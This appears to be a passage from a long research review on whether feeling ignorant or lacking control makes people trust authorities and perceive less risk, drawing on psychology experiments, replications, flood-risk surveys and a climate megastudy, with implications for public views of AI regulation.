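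Neither study measured trust in the government. Their results fit the proposed chain, but by themselves they can't show that people avoid information to protect that trust.

### The whole chain in one experiment

Shepherd and Kay tested all the links together in their fifth study, with 58 Canadian adults in the spring of 2010. Participants read either the simple or the difficult text about the economy. To measure helplessness, Shepherd and Kay then asked them which of 18 things they could do themselves to get through the recession, such as growing food, babysitting or walking dogs. People who had read the difficult text ticked 5.07 on average, compared with 7.23 for the others. They also felt more dependent on the government (4.83 against 3.64) and trusted it more to manage the economy (4.94 against 3.66). They were also more inclined to avoid economic news (3.12 against 2.40 on a seven-point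 scale).

The three experiments that measured trust had results in the same direction, but their estimates are very imprecise. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Subject | Participants | Trust after the plain text | Trust after the difficult text | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of fusion | 48 students | 5.39 | 6.31 | 0.92 (0.03 to 1.81) |
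| Cellulosic biofuel | 46 students | 4.53 | 5.37 | 0.84 (0.00 to 1.68) |
| The economy in recession | 58 adults | 3.66 | 4.94 | 1.28 (0.35 to 2.21) |

In the two student studies, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points on a nine-point scale. The p-values were .04 and .05, so a few different answers could have made either result non-significant. The evidence from the recession study is stronger, but even people who had read the difficult text averaged just below the midpoint. They doubted the government less than the others did, but on average they still didn't believe that it had the economy under control.

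Experiments this small should fail fairly often even if the effect is real, so three positive results out of three are less reassuring than they may seem. Suppose that difficult texts raise trust by 0.6 standard deviations, roughly what the student studies found. An experiment with 48 people would then produce a significant result only about half the time, and the chance of all three succeeding would be about one in six. Shepherd and Kay may have been lucky, the effect may be larger, or unsuccessful studies may have gone unpublished, as is common in psychology. Shepherd's (2012) thesis, *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, which has nearly the same title as the article, reports seven studies that support the chain, but they come from the same laboratory and are not an independent check.

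The order of the links is also uncertain. Participants answered questions about helplessness, dependence, trust and avoidance in that order, so someone who had just agreed that the public depends on the government may have wanted to answer the next questions consistently. Shepherd and Kay compared their model with two alternatives, one of which put avoidance before trust, and reported that their own fitted best. With only 58 people, comparisons of this kind are weak evidence. For the model that put avoidance before trust, the article also gives a chi-square (a measure of how badly a model fits) of 8.64 with four degrees of freedom. That corresponds to a p-value of .07, not the .003 printed beside it.

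Shepherd and Kay also report that trust correlated with avoidance only among people who had read the difficult text. We would expect this if people who feel ignorant avoid news to protect their trust, while people who feel better informed have no need to. But the result compares two correlations in groups of about 30, and correlations in groups that small vary a lot by chance.

All three experiments on trust took place in Canada, while the two studies that measured only avoidance used Americans, so the article doesn't show whether difficult texts raise Americans' trust in their government. Shepherd and Kay concede that some people react against feeling dependent, citing the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street protests as signs that not everyone responds to a crisis by trusting the authorities. They also have no data over time to show that avoiding information leads to more ignorance and more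 trust.

A later article, *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (Shepherd and Kay, 2014), examined the financial crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. It found that when people thought the government was competent and able to act, they became less inclined to learn about the crisis or get involved. The finding is relevant to AI because it suggests that confidence in the authorities can reduce public engagement even during an obvious emergency. But it is weak evidence about motives, because most people have good reason to leave an oil spill to a competent agency that is already dealing with it.

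### Taking away personal control

The difficult texts were meant to make people feel ignorant, but researchers testing compensatory control theory have more often tried to make people feel that they lack control over what happens to them. In the first experiment in *God and the Government*, Kay and his colleagues asked some participants to recall a recent good event over which they had total control, and others to recall one over which they had none. Both groups recalled good events so that a difference in mood would not explain the results.

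Some participants then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events in the universe. Those who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more strongly in a controlling God. Other participants answered questions that described God as a creator, and the memory task made no difference to their answers. Kay and his colleagues concluded that people were looking for a source of control, since a wish for religious comfort in general should have strengthened belief in a creator too.

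The same article reports that threats to personal control led people to defend their political system. This is more relevant to AI than the finding about God, but people can defend a political system without thinking its officials are competent.

Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. The original result had come from about nine people in each group. Kay co-authored the new study, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of hostile critics. It was a registered report, in which researchers and reviewers agree on the hypotheses and analysis before anyone collects data, so that researchers can't change their analysis after seeing the results.

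The effect did not appear in either country. On a seven-point scale, the Dutch participants who had recalled an uncontrollable event rated their belief in a controlling God at 2.55, and those who had recalled a controllable one rated it at 2.76. The American ratings were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. Hoogeveen and her colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. After adjusting for how religious participants were, they found that the Dutch results were about 5 times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the American results about 11 times more likely.

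This replication did not test trust in government. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch, who are less religious than Americans and have a stronger welfare state, may turn to the government or science rather than God for a sense of control, but they asked participants nothing that could test this.

The experiment may also not have tested the theory, which predicts a stronger belief in God only if people feel a loss of control. Participants did recall the kind of event they were asked for. The Dutch, for instance, rated their control over the event at 5.62 if it was controllable and 2.85 if it was not. But people who had recalled an uncontrollable event felt just as much in control of their lives as the others. One American had written about a neighbour who quietly paid for dinner, which is unlikely to make someone feel less in control of their life.

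Supporters of the theory could therefore blame the method rather than the theory. But many of the experiments that support it used similar methods, so their results would be in doubt too. If recalling a pleasant surprise doesn't make people feel powerless, we need another explanation for the original result, and with nine people per group, chance is an obvious candidate. Kay and his colleagues had found in a separate pilot study that the task lowered people's sense of control, so it may work in some settings. They didn't check this in the main experiment because they thought people would recover their sense of control by affirming their belief in God. Such a recovery can't explain the failure in the replication, because belief in God did not rise there.

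Hoogeveen and her colleagues did find one result that fits the theory. The American participants who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God. The correlation was small (−0.14), and there was practically none among the Dutch. The researchers also mention an obvious alternative explanation, which is that someone who believes God directs events has a reason to feel less in control of them. A survey that found helpless people trusting their government more would have a similar problem, because people who trust the government to run things may see little need to do so themselves.

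### How large is the effect of losing control?

Before the large replication, seven studies had tested whether a threat to control strengthens belief in a controlling God, each as part of a larger design. When Hoogeveen and her colleagues combined the earlier results, they found strong evidence for the effect, although its size varied a good deal between studies. Only one study was compelling by itself. It came from a conference poster on which one group appears to average about 7.8 on what was apparently a seven-point scale. Hoogeveen's team asked the poster's authors for an explanation and received no reply.

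In 2015 Landau, Kay and Whitson published a broader meta-analysis of 55 studies of what people do when they lose control. The outcomes all involved finding structure or order in the world. Hoogeveen and colleagues report that the average correlation was 0.24, a small to medium effect in psychology. That corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between people whose control the experimenters had threatened and people in the comparison group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had lost control would have the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

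This average is too high if unsuccessful studies are missing from it. Suppose losing control changes people's answers by 0.38 standard deviations, and many researchers each test this on 48 people. Their estimates will vary around 0.38 by chance, and with so few people, only an estimate of about 0.58 or more will be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant results, the average published estimate will be about 0.75, roughly twice the true effect. Even if losing control had no effect, about one experiment in 40 would produce a significant result in the predicted direction, and a journal might publish it.

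Statisticians look for missing studies by comparing large and small ones. Small studies are less precise, so chance should lead some to overestimate the effect and others to underestimate it. If nearly all the small studies report large effects, those with disappointing results probably went unpublished. Landau and his colleagues saw no sign of this. But when van Elk and Lodder repeated the meta-analysis, they found that the original had overstated the studies' standard errors, possibly through a coding error. This made the studies look equally imprecise, so it was hard to tell large ones from small ones. With the standard errors corrected, van Elk and Lodder found strong evidence of publication bias. Adjusting for this bias lowered their average correlation from 0.26 to 0.186.

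At 0.186, the difference between the groups is about 0.38 standard deviations, and the 64% in the comparison above falls to about 61%. An experiment with 48 people would detect an effect of this size only about a quarter of the time. According to Hoogeveen and her colleagues, the original experiment on God would have had a 12% chance. The corrected figure is uncertain because van Elk and Lodder had to estimate the results of studies they had never seen. It is also an average across many different outcomes, so trust in government may not change by the same amount.

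*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control saw more images in visual noise, more conspiracies and more false patterns in stock market information. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reported seven new experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy theories, belief in the paranormal and the tendency to detect agents, and found that threatening people's control affected none of these. Van Elk and Lodder too concluded that recalling an uncontrollable event may not do much to make people feel powerless.

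Previously unpublished work on the theory has also continued to appear. *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* (Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche, 2026) is what the journal calls a "file drawer report" on how people react to threats to their control. Such reports should eventually make averages such as 0.186 easier to trust, whether they raise or lower them.

These failures count less directly against Shepherd and Kay, who used difficult texts instead of memories. Their texts made people feel more ignorant, and in the recession study people also ticked fewer things they could do to help themselves, so one can reasonably argue that their method works better. But their experiments on trust were about as small as others in this literature that proved unreliable, and only a larger replication could show whether their results are more robust.

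### Replications, and a version about AI

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Shepherd and Kay's studies. FORRT's entry for *God and the Government* lists only the failed replication by Hoogeveen and her colleagues, which did not cover the experiment on support for the political system. Meyers (2019) reports a related effect in *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion*. But people who have just realised how little they know have good reason to defer to economists, so this is weak evidence that they defer for comfort.

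It isn't clear whether anyone has run Shepherd and Kay's experiment with AI as the subject. In a simple version, experimenters would give one group a plain account of how an AI system works and another group a technical one, then give both the same warning about its dangers. They would then ask participants whether the regulator is able to manage the danger and, separately, whether it wants to. They could ask the same about a foreign developer, to rule out patriotism as the reason for any increase in trust.

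Jargon can be informative, so a third group could read the plain account after failing a very difficult quiz about AI. The quiz would make them feel ignorant without describing what the experts know. If it raised their opinion of the regulator's ability as much as the jargon did, a desire for comfort would explain the effect better than an inference about expertise. With about 110 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations.

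The result could be weaker for AI than for the economy. Shepherd and Kay advise educators to explain public issues simply and to emphasise local and individual causes, so that people don't leave everything to the government. During a recession, a person who understands the economy better may think of more ways to save or earn money. But a clear explanation of AI would give most people few new ways to protect themselves from a catastrophe. People who read it might feel less ignorant than those who read one full of jargon, but almost as helpless, so the two groups might trust the government about equally.

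The chain also begins with feeling ignorant, and many people who know little about a subject don't feel that way. Shepherd and Kay cite research showing that unskilled people tend to overestimate their abilities. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel they understand AI well. On this theory, they would have less reason to feel dependent on the government, and an experimenter would first have to shake their confidence.

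## Surveys of many hazards: does trust in authorities lower perceived risk?

Shepherd and Kay's experiments tested whether feeling ignorant makes people trust the government. Trust comforts people only if it makes the danger seem smaller, and most of the evidence on whether it does comes from surveys. Researchers ask each person about dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, and check whether those who trust the authorities see less risk.

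Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that the effect of trust on perceived risk depends on how much people know about the hazard. Someone who knows little about pesticides can't judge the danger directly, but if they trust the officials who regulate pesticides, they conclude that the risks are small and the benefits large. Someone who knows the subject doesn't need this shortcut, so their trust in the officials should make little difference. The shortcut doesn't require a wish for comfort, and it is often sensible.

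Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 students at Western Washington University to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities managing each one, and their own knowledge of it. For hazards the students knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw much lower risks and higher benefits. For hazards they knew well, trust was not significantly correlated with perceived risks or benefits. But with 91 people a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so trust may have mattered a little for the familiar hazards too.

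### A larger replication

More than twenty years later, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people, of whom 446 were Americans recruited online and the rest were students in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants rated the original 25 hazards and eight more, which gave 35,310 sets of answers. The researchers preregistered their main analysis.

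People used seven-point scales to rate how risky each hazard was for their country as a whole and how much they knew about its risks and benefits. They used the same scale to answer "how much confidence do you have in the authorities regulating the following items?" Pauer and colleagues call this competence-based trust, meaning confidence that an authority is able to manage a risk, rather than confidence that it means well. But the question doesn't mention ability, so the answers may also reflect doubts about officials' intentions, as with the survey questions about confidence in government.

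People who trusted the authorities more saw less risk. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher rated the risk about 0.16 standard deviations lower, or roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The slope was steeper when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard (−0.18) than when they felt they knew relatively little (−0.15), the reverse of the pattern Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported. This difference was statistically significant (p = .003). Knowledge made no reliable difference to the link between trust and perceived benefits.

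I̶t would be a mistake to make much of the reversal.

With 35,310 sets of answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and −0.15 and −0.18 are practically the same. The simplest reading is that how much people feel they know hardly matters. Pauer and colleagues got similar results when they kept to the original 25 hazards, used the original method of analysis, or took account of age, education, gender and politics. They suggest that the 2000 result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that people may now rely less on authorities because they can look things up online.

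The abstract of the replication mentions AI as an example of a complex risk, but AI was not among the 33 hazards. The averages for some of those that were give an idea of how trust varies:

| Hazard | Risk to the country | Trust in the authorities | Felt knowledge | Felt control (4 = the right amount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6.02 | 2.64 | 5.45 | 2.01 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5.71 | 3.59 | 4.29 | 1.79 |
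| Nuclear power | 4.57 | 3.85 | 4.11 | 2.10 |
| Social media | 4.39 | 2.77 | 5.69 | 3.59 |
| Asteroid impacts | 3.92 | 3.18 | 3.00 | 2.03 |
| Commercial aviation | 3.27 | 4.30 | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| Biotechnology | 3.16 | 4.27 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| Vaccinations | 2.40 | 4.79 | 5.09 | 3.57 |
| Bicycles | 2.23 | 4.95 | 5.30 | 4.09 |

People did not generally trust the authorities to control the hazards they considered riskiest. Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale for each of the top five (climate change, nuclear weapons, smoking, handguns and viral infections). Across all 33 hazards, the published averages for risk and trust have a correlation of −0.73. This may be because trust makes hazards seem safer, but it may also be because fear of a hazard makes people think badly of the authorities in charge of it.

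AI's place in the table is hard to guess. Biotechnology is an advanced technology that people felt they knew little about, and they trusted its regulators fairly well. Social media is closer to AI in that software companies run it, and people trusted regulators less only on climate change and lobbying.

The averages also give little support to the idea that ignorance leads to trust. Across the 33 hazards, felt knowledge and trust were practically unrelated. People who felt they knew more trusted the authorities very slightly more (a correlation of 0.06). Shepherd and Kay would have predicted less trust among them, although people who feel ignorant may differ from others in ways that hide an effect.

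### Control instead of knowledge

Pauer and colleagues also studied personal control, but they had described this plan only vaguely in advance, so they treat the results as exploratory. They asked how much control people felt they had over each hazard's risks and benefits for their own lives, from "much less than I would like" to "much more than I would like". A low score means that someone wants more control, and a person who is happy to leave nuclear power to others could score 4.

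Trust was more strongly associated with lower perceived risk when people felt they had little control, with a slope of −0.13 at low control and −0.10 at high control. Pauer and colleagues take this as a sign that people who can't control a danger judge it by their confidence in those who can, in line with compensatory control theory. They calculate that control accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the strength of this association, but the difference between the two slopes is no larger than the difference for knowledge, which seemed too small to matter.

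Experience with a hazard also seemed to matter. For hazards people often encountered, the slope was −0.27 at low control and −0.20 at high control. For those they seldom encountered, it was −0.17 at both levels. These slopes seem to be on a different scale from the earlier ones, so they are best compared only with each other. It is unclear what this pattern, if it is real, implies for AI, since many people use chatbots every day but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

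The earlier evidence for the role of control comes from *Trust is good, control is better* (Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2022. It reports three surveys, with 1,938 participants in total, on the coronavirus pandemic, the climate crisis and the suffering of farmed animals. Here too, trust was more closely related to perceived threat among people who lacked control. This held after accounting for perceived knowledge, political orientation and views about who was responsible.

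In these surveys, however, it mattered whether people thought government bodies were willing to avert the threat. Beliefs about government competence did not have the same effect, and neither did trust in anyone else. This makes the two articles hard to combine, because the 33-hazard analysis of control used the question about confidence in regulators. Together they suggest that trust matters somewhat more to people who lack control, but they don't show whether those people are relying on the authorities' skill or their good intentions.

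In the three surveys, trust was also indirectly associated with doing less about the threat and with less support for policies against it among people who lacked control. Someone who trusts the government to deal with climate change may therefore be less inclined to support the policies it needs to do so.

### Why lack of control is weak evidence of a motive

These results can be explained without a wish for comfort, because people who can't do much about a hazard have good reason to care more about who is managing it. Suppose one person thinks that 80% of a danger depends on the authorities and another thinks that 20% does. If both become 10 percentage points more confident that the authorities will do their part, the first should lower their estimate of the danger by 8 points and the second by 2.

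In the correlations that Pauer and colleagues publish, people who felt more satisfied with their control also trusted the authorities more, with a correlation of 0.27. The averages for the 33 hazards show the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.54 between control and trust. For example, people felt they had far too little control over climate change, and they had less confidence in the authorities on that hazard than on any other. A comforting motive would predict the opposite, that people who lack control trust the authorities more.

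If this correlation came from people who tick high numbers whatever the question, felt knowledge and control should also have been correlated, but their correlation was only 0.05. A better explanation is that people who think the authorities are doing a good job see less need for control of their own. Helplessness could still raise trust a little without showing up in these figures, if bad experiences with the authorities lower both trust and the sense of control. The surveys can't rule that out, but they show no sign of it.

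### Relying on a dike

People rarely see what the authorities do about most of the 33 hazards, but anyone who lives behind a dike can see that flood protection. Households can also take some precautions against floods themselves, so researchers can ask whether people who trust the authorities prepare less.

Terpstra (2011), in *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed two Dutch coastal communities, with 169 and 244 respondents, and a river area with 658. People who trusted public flood protection more thought a flood was less likely and felt less dread about it, and both lower perceived likelihood and less dread were associated with weaker intentions to prepare. *Flooding in the Netherlands*, a survey of 629 residents of The Hague, also supports the idea that people's preparations depend on their feelings about floods as well as on how likely they think one is. According to CARISMAND's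 *Trust in authorities becomes particularly important when it comes to risk preparedness*, Grothmann and Reusswig similarly found that people in Germany with more faith in flood defences saw less risk and took fewer precautions.

Terpstra's doctoral research, which covered more than 3,500 Dutch citizens, suggests that trust only partly explains why people do not prepare for floods. The University of Twente's *Poor government communication on the risk of floods* reports that hardly anyone planned to take precautions in the next ten years. Terpstra attributes this partly to complacency, after long periods without a flood and with a high level of protection, but he also points out that people have few ways of protecting themselves. He criticises the government for reassuring people that they are safe instead of explaining what could happen in a flood.

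Relaxing behind a sound dike is reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that protecting a house against water costs €200 a year and would prevent €50,000 of damage in a flood. The protection is worth buying only if the chance of a flood is greater than 1 in 250 a year. A household behind a dike that fails once in 1,000 years on average can sensibly do without it. If the dike really fails once in 100 years, a household without protection loses an average of €300 a year, after subtracting the €200 it saves. The household's trust and behaviour are the same in both cases, so researchers can't determine from a survey of attitudes whether the trust is justified.

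People can't easily tell from their own experience how safe a dike is. A dike that fails on average once in 1,000 years has about a 94% chance of lasting 60 years without a flood, and one that fails once in 100 years still has a 55% chance. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to live behind either dike should, after 60 years without a flood, be only 63% confident that theirs is the safer one. To be more confident, they need other evidence, such as inspections or the dike's design.

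False security is easier to recognise when people draw a conclusion that the strength of a dike doesn't justify. A strong dike makes a flood less likely, but if it fails the water may be just as deep. According to CARISMAND, Terpstra found that people with high trust in flood protection expected floods to be smaller as well as rarer. *Analysis of public flood risk perception in Zeeland and Limburg*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, points out that Dutch flood defences have never been more robust, but the country has become more vulnerable because it has more people and wealth to lose. Someone behind a very good dike may therefore be right to think a flood unlikely, but it still makes sense for them to learn an evacuation route, since doing so takes almost no effort.

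People can also rely on the authorities without feeling safe. *The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on floods, earthquakes, wildfires and other natural hazards. It concluded that personal experience and trust in authorities affect perceived risk more than age, gender, education or income do. But it also found that people who see a high risk don't necessarily prepare for it. Some may think that preparing is the government's job and wait for it to act. These people would look worried in an opinion survey even though they are relying on the authorities.

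### What the correlations cannot settle

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveying people on a single occasion. *Perception and Communication of Flood Risks* (Kellens, Terpstra and De Maeyer, 2013) reviewed 57 studies of how the public sees flood risk, and all but two used surveys of this kind. Terpstra fitted a statistical model in which trust affects perceived risk, and the survey answers were consistent with it. But he assumed the direction of the effects, and a model with some of them reversed might have fitted the same answers.

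Low perceived risk may raise trust, rather than the other way around. Someone who thinks that flying is safe has a reason to think that aviation regulators are good at their jobs. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the research he had helped to start, Siegrist (2021) accepts that surveys reveal little about causes and calls for experiments on whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

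A general attitude may also explain both trust and low perceived risk. A person who likes nuclear power may consider it safe, useful and well regulated without having thought separately about any of these. Psychologists call this judging of risks and benefits by feeling the affect heuristic, and the surveys are consistent with it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that students who saw a hazard as riskier also saw it as less beneficial, although there is no general reason why dangerous things should be less useful. In the replication, trust was as closely related to higher perceived benefits as to lower perceived risks, with slopes of 0.16 and −0.16. A good regulator makes X-rays safer but probably not much more useful, so confidence in regulation probably doesn't fully explain the link between trust and benefits.

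However, *Trust is good, control is better* found the same results after taking the affect heuristic into account. This makes it less likely that a general attitude explains why trust matters more to people who lack control. A general attitude could still be the explanation, because a few survey questions may not capture everything people feel about a subject.

Trust can also make people more worried. Authorities issue warnings as well as reassurances, and people who trust them are more likely to believe both. Pauer and colleagues note that for some hazards, people who trust the authorities more see more risk. An average such as −0.16 may therefore include both people the authorities have reassured and people they have alarmed. How trust affects worry about AI would depend partly on what the authorities say about it.

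Following people over time helps a little, because later responses to a risk can't have caused earlier trust. Visschers and Siegrist, whom Pauer and colleagues cite, found that people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how they responded to the risk afterwards. But someone who had liked nuclear power for years might both trust the experts before the accident and remain calm after it.

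An experiment could separate these explanations better. Researchers could randomly choose some people to learn about a regulator's record, tell them nothing new about the hazard, and then ask how dangerous the hazard is. They could tell the others only about the hazard and ask how much they trust the regulator. If only the information about the regulator changed people's answers, trust would probably be the cause. This still wouldn't show that people were motivated by a wish for comfort, since learning that a regulator is competent is a good reason to think the danger is smaller.

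## Climate change: surveys, framing experiments and a 63-country test

In the survey of 33 hazards, people had less confidence in the authorities on climate change than on anything else. But a frightened person can find comfort without trusting the authorities, by deciding that scientists have exaggerated the danger. Most of the psychologists who have applied system justification theory to climate change have studied this kind of denial. Someone who denies a danger doesn't need anyone to manage it, so this research bears only indirectly on the belief that authorities will manage AI. It does test the theories on a danger that is technical, frightening and beyond any one person's control, and the largest test had nearly 60,000 participants.

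### Denying the problem to defend the system

Accepting that the climate is changing means accepting that power stations, cars and cheap flights do serious harm, and that governments have allowed it. If people are motivated to defend the economy they live in, they should be inclined to doubt that the climate is changing.

In 2010 Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith published evidence that people who scored higher on the general system justification scale were more likely to deny environmental problems. Members of the team explain the findings in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*. Men and conservatives were more sceptical than women and liberals. They also thought American society fairer and more legitimate, which accounted for part of the difference.

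These are correlations, and they can be explained without assuming a motive. A person who sincerely agrees that "Most policies serve the greater good" has a reason to doubt that a grave danger is going unaddressed. They may think the government would have done something by now if things were as bad as the scientists claim. This is the argument from official silence described earlier, except that the person concludes that the danger is small, not that officials are handling it.

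Jost's theory also implies that presenting change as a means of preserving the system can win over people who defend it. In their third study, Feygina and her colleagues gave some students a passage that described protecting the environment as patriotic and as helping to preserve the American way of life. They then asked all the students what they intended to do for the environment and whether they would sign environmental petitions. They reported that the passage removed the negative link between system justification and environmentalism.

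The study had 41 participants, all undergraduates at New York University and 30 of them women. Its key result is the difference between two correlations, each from about 20 people. For that difference to be statistically significant, the correlation between system justification and willingness to act would have to be about −0.32 in one group and about +0.32 in the other. A passage of text is unlikely to have so large an effect, so a significant result from a study this small is probably due in large part to luck.

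A later team repeated the experiment with 567 American adults aged 18 to 93, enough to detect a change from about −0.08 to +0.08. They called it a close rather than a direct replication because they ran it online instead of in a laboratory, added attention checks, and replaced the petitions with ones on current issues. Their paper's title, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, summarizes the result. The original effect may have been partly chance. It may also hold for New York students in a laboratory but not for the wider public, in which case it would be of little use for predicting how the public reacts to AI.

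In 2016 Erin Hennes, Feygina, Jost and others reported three studies in which people learned scientific facts about climate change and later had to recall them. Unlike opinions about the environment, memories of a text can be checked for accuracy. People who were inclined to justify the economic system remembered the evidence as less serious than it was, and those who did so were also more sceptical about climate change. In the first study, the experimenters induced some people to justify the system and found the same distortion. Sceptics who have forgotten a number may guess a low one, which would explain the correlations without a motive, but not this experimental result.

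In the last study, some participants learned that the economy was recovering. Among people who scored high on system justification, those who heard this news remembered the climate facts as more serious than those who didn't. The theory can explain this, since a healthy economy needs less defending. But among people with low scores, those who heard the news remembered the facts as less serious, and it isn't clear why people with little wish to defend the economy would do that.

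If people remember warnings about AI in the same way, someone could read an accurate report that a company had skipped its safety tests and later recall, without anyone misleading them, that the lapse was minor. However, the climate studies tested memory for facts about the danger, not about the competence of the people managing it.

### Frightening news and a just world

Climate change will hurt many people who did little to cause it, including children. Feinberg and Willer (2011) suggested in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire warnings therefore threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting the warnings.

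Their first experiment used students at the University of California, Berkeley (97 of them, according to a Freakonomics post quoted by Blackman, 2011). The students rated their scepticism about global warming and their agreement with statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", then read a news article. Every version of the article opened with facts from the United Nations' climate panel, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce carbon emissions (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*).

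Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that the students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. The hopeful ending made students less sceptical, including those with strong just-world beliefs.

Only one of the two endings offered a remedy, which was technological, so they differed in more than how frightening they were. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, one of the psychologists behind compensatory control theory, published experiments on what they call solution aversion. Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures together with a proposed solution. When the solution was government regulation, 22% accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when the solution relied on the free market and green technology. So some of Feinberg and Willer's students may have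 rejected the dire article because they expected higher taxes, regardless of whether they believed in a just world. If conservative students also believe more strongly in a just world, solution aversion could produce the pattern Feinberg and Willer found.

The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world. The researchers recruited 45 participants through the classified-ads site Craigslist and had them unscramble sentences. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* gives the examples "Somehow justice will always prevail" for half of the participants and "Often, justice will not prevail" for the other half. All the participants then watched videos that showed global warming as a threat to innocent children. Those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

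Random assignment rules out differences in politics as a systematic explanation. But with 45 people, only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would reach significance. Psychologists have also had trouble replicating other experiments in which unscrambling a few sentences was supposed to change people's behaviour. Feinberg and Willer's explanation also combines two theories, because believing the world is orderly is different from believing it is just, and a warning might threaten either belief.

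### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is a megastudy, which tests many methods at once on the same outcomes. This makes the methods easier to compare than in separate experiments with different participants and questions. The team asked researchers around the world for ways to increase belief in climate change and action on it, reduced the 36 proposals to 11, and tested these on people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They analysed the answers of the 59,440 participants who passed the attention checks and completed a practice task, or about 5,000 for each method. A comparison group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

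Participants then rated four statements about climate change, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", and nine policies, such as higher taxes on fossil fuels. They also said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a tree for each page completed, up to eight. This last measure is useful because participants had to do tedious work to appear environmentally friendly.

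Three of the researchers, Ondrej Buchel, Michael Tyrala and Andrej Findor, contributed a message based on the work of Feygina and her colleagues. It described how the place where people live shapes their food, sports, customs and plans for old age, then gave examples of damage from climate change in the participant's own country. The American version mentioned that floods put a quarter of Americans at risk of losing their homes. The message included pictures of the country and ended with an appeal to national pride: "It is patriotic to conserve the country's natural resources." Jost reviewed the message before the study began, so a disappointing result would be hard to attribute to a misreading of his theory.

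None of the 11 messages had much effect. A message that made climate disasters feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The system-justification message had smaller average effects on both. Nearly all the messages made people more willing to share the post, but the largest effect (12.1%) again came from a different message, which was deliberately gloomy. No message led people to plant more trees than the comparison group.

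Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*) analysed the same experiment by political outlook, using the 51,224 participants from 60 countries for whom this was possible. The researchers split each country's sample into a more liberal half and a more conservative half, at the median of participants' self-placement on a liberal-to-conservative scale. The table gives the averages without any message and the effect of the system-justification message.

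| Outcome | Liberals, no message | Conservatives, no message | Effect on liberals | Effect on conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | 80.7 | 74.2 | Increase | Increase |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | 70.5 | 67.1 | Increase | No reliable change |
| Trees planted (0–8) | 5.02 | 5.09 | No reliable change | Decrease |

If the theory is right, the message should help most with conservatives, since they are supposed to be the ones defending the system. It raised their belief in climate change but didn't reliably raise their support for policies, and they planted fewer trees after reading it. The policy result doesn't show that the message worked better on liberals, because an effect can be significant in one group and fall just short in another. When Berkebile-Weinberg and her colleagues compared the groups directly, only the gloomy message had a reliably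 different effect on their policy support. Even so, the megastudy gives no sign of the special effect on system-justifiers reported from the 2010 experiment.

The results were better in the United States, where Feygina and her colleagues had worked. In a large, nationally representative American sample, the patriotic message raised belief, policy support and willingness to share among people on both the left and the right. More generally, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the top messages had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the world as a whole.

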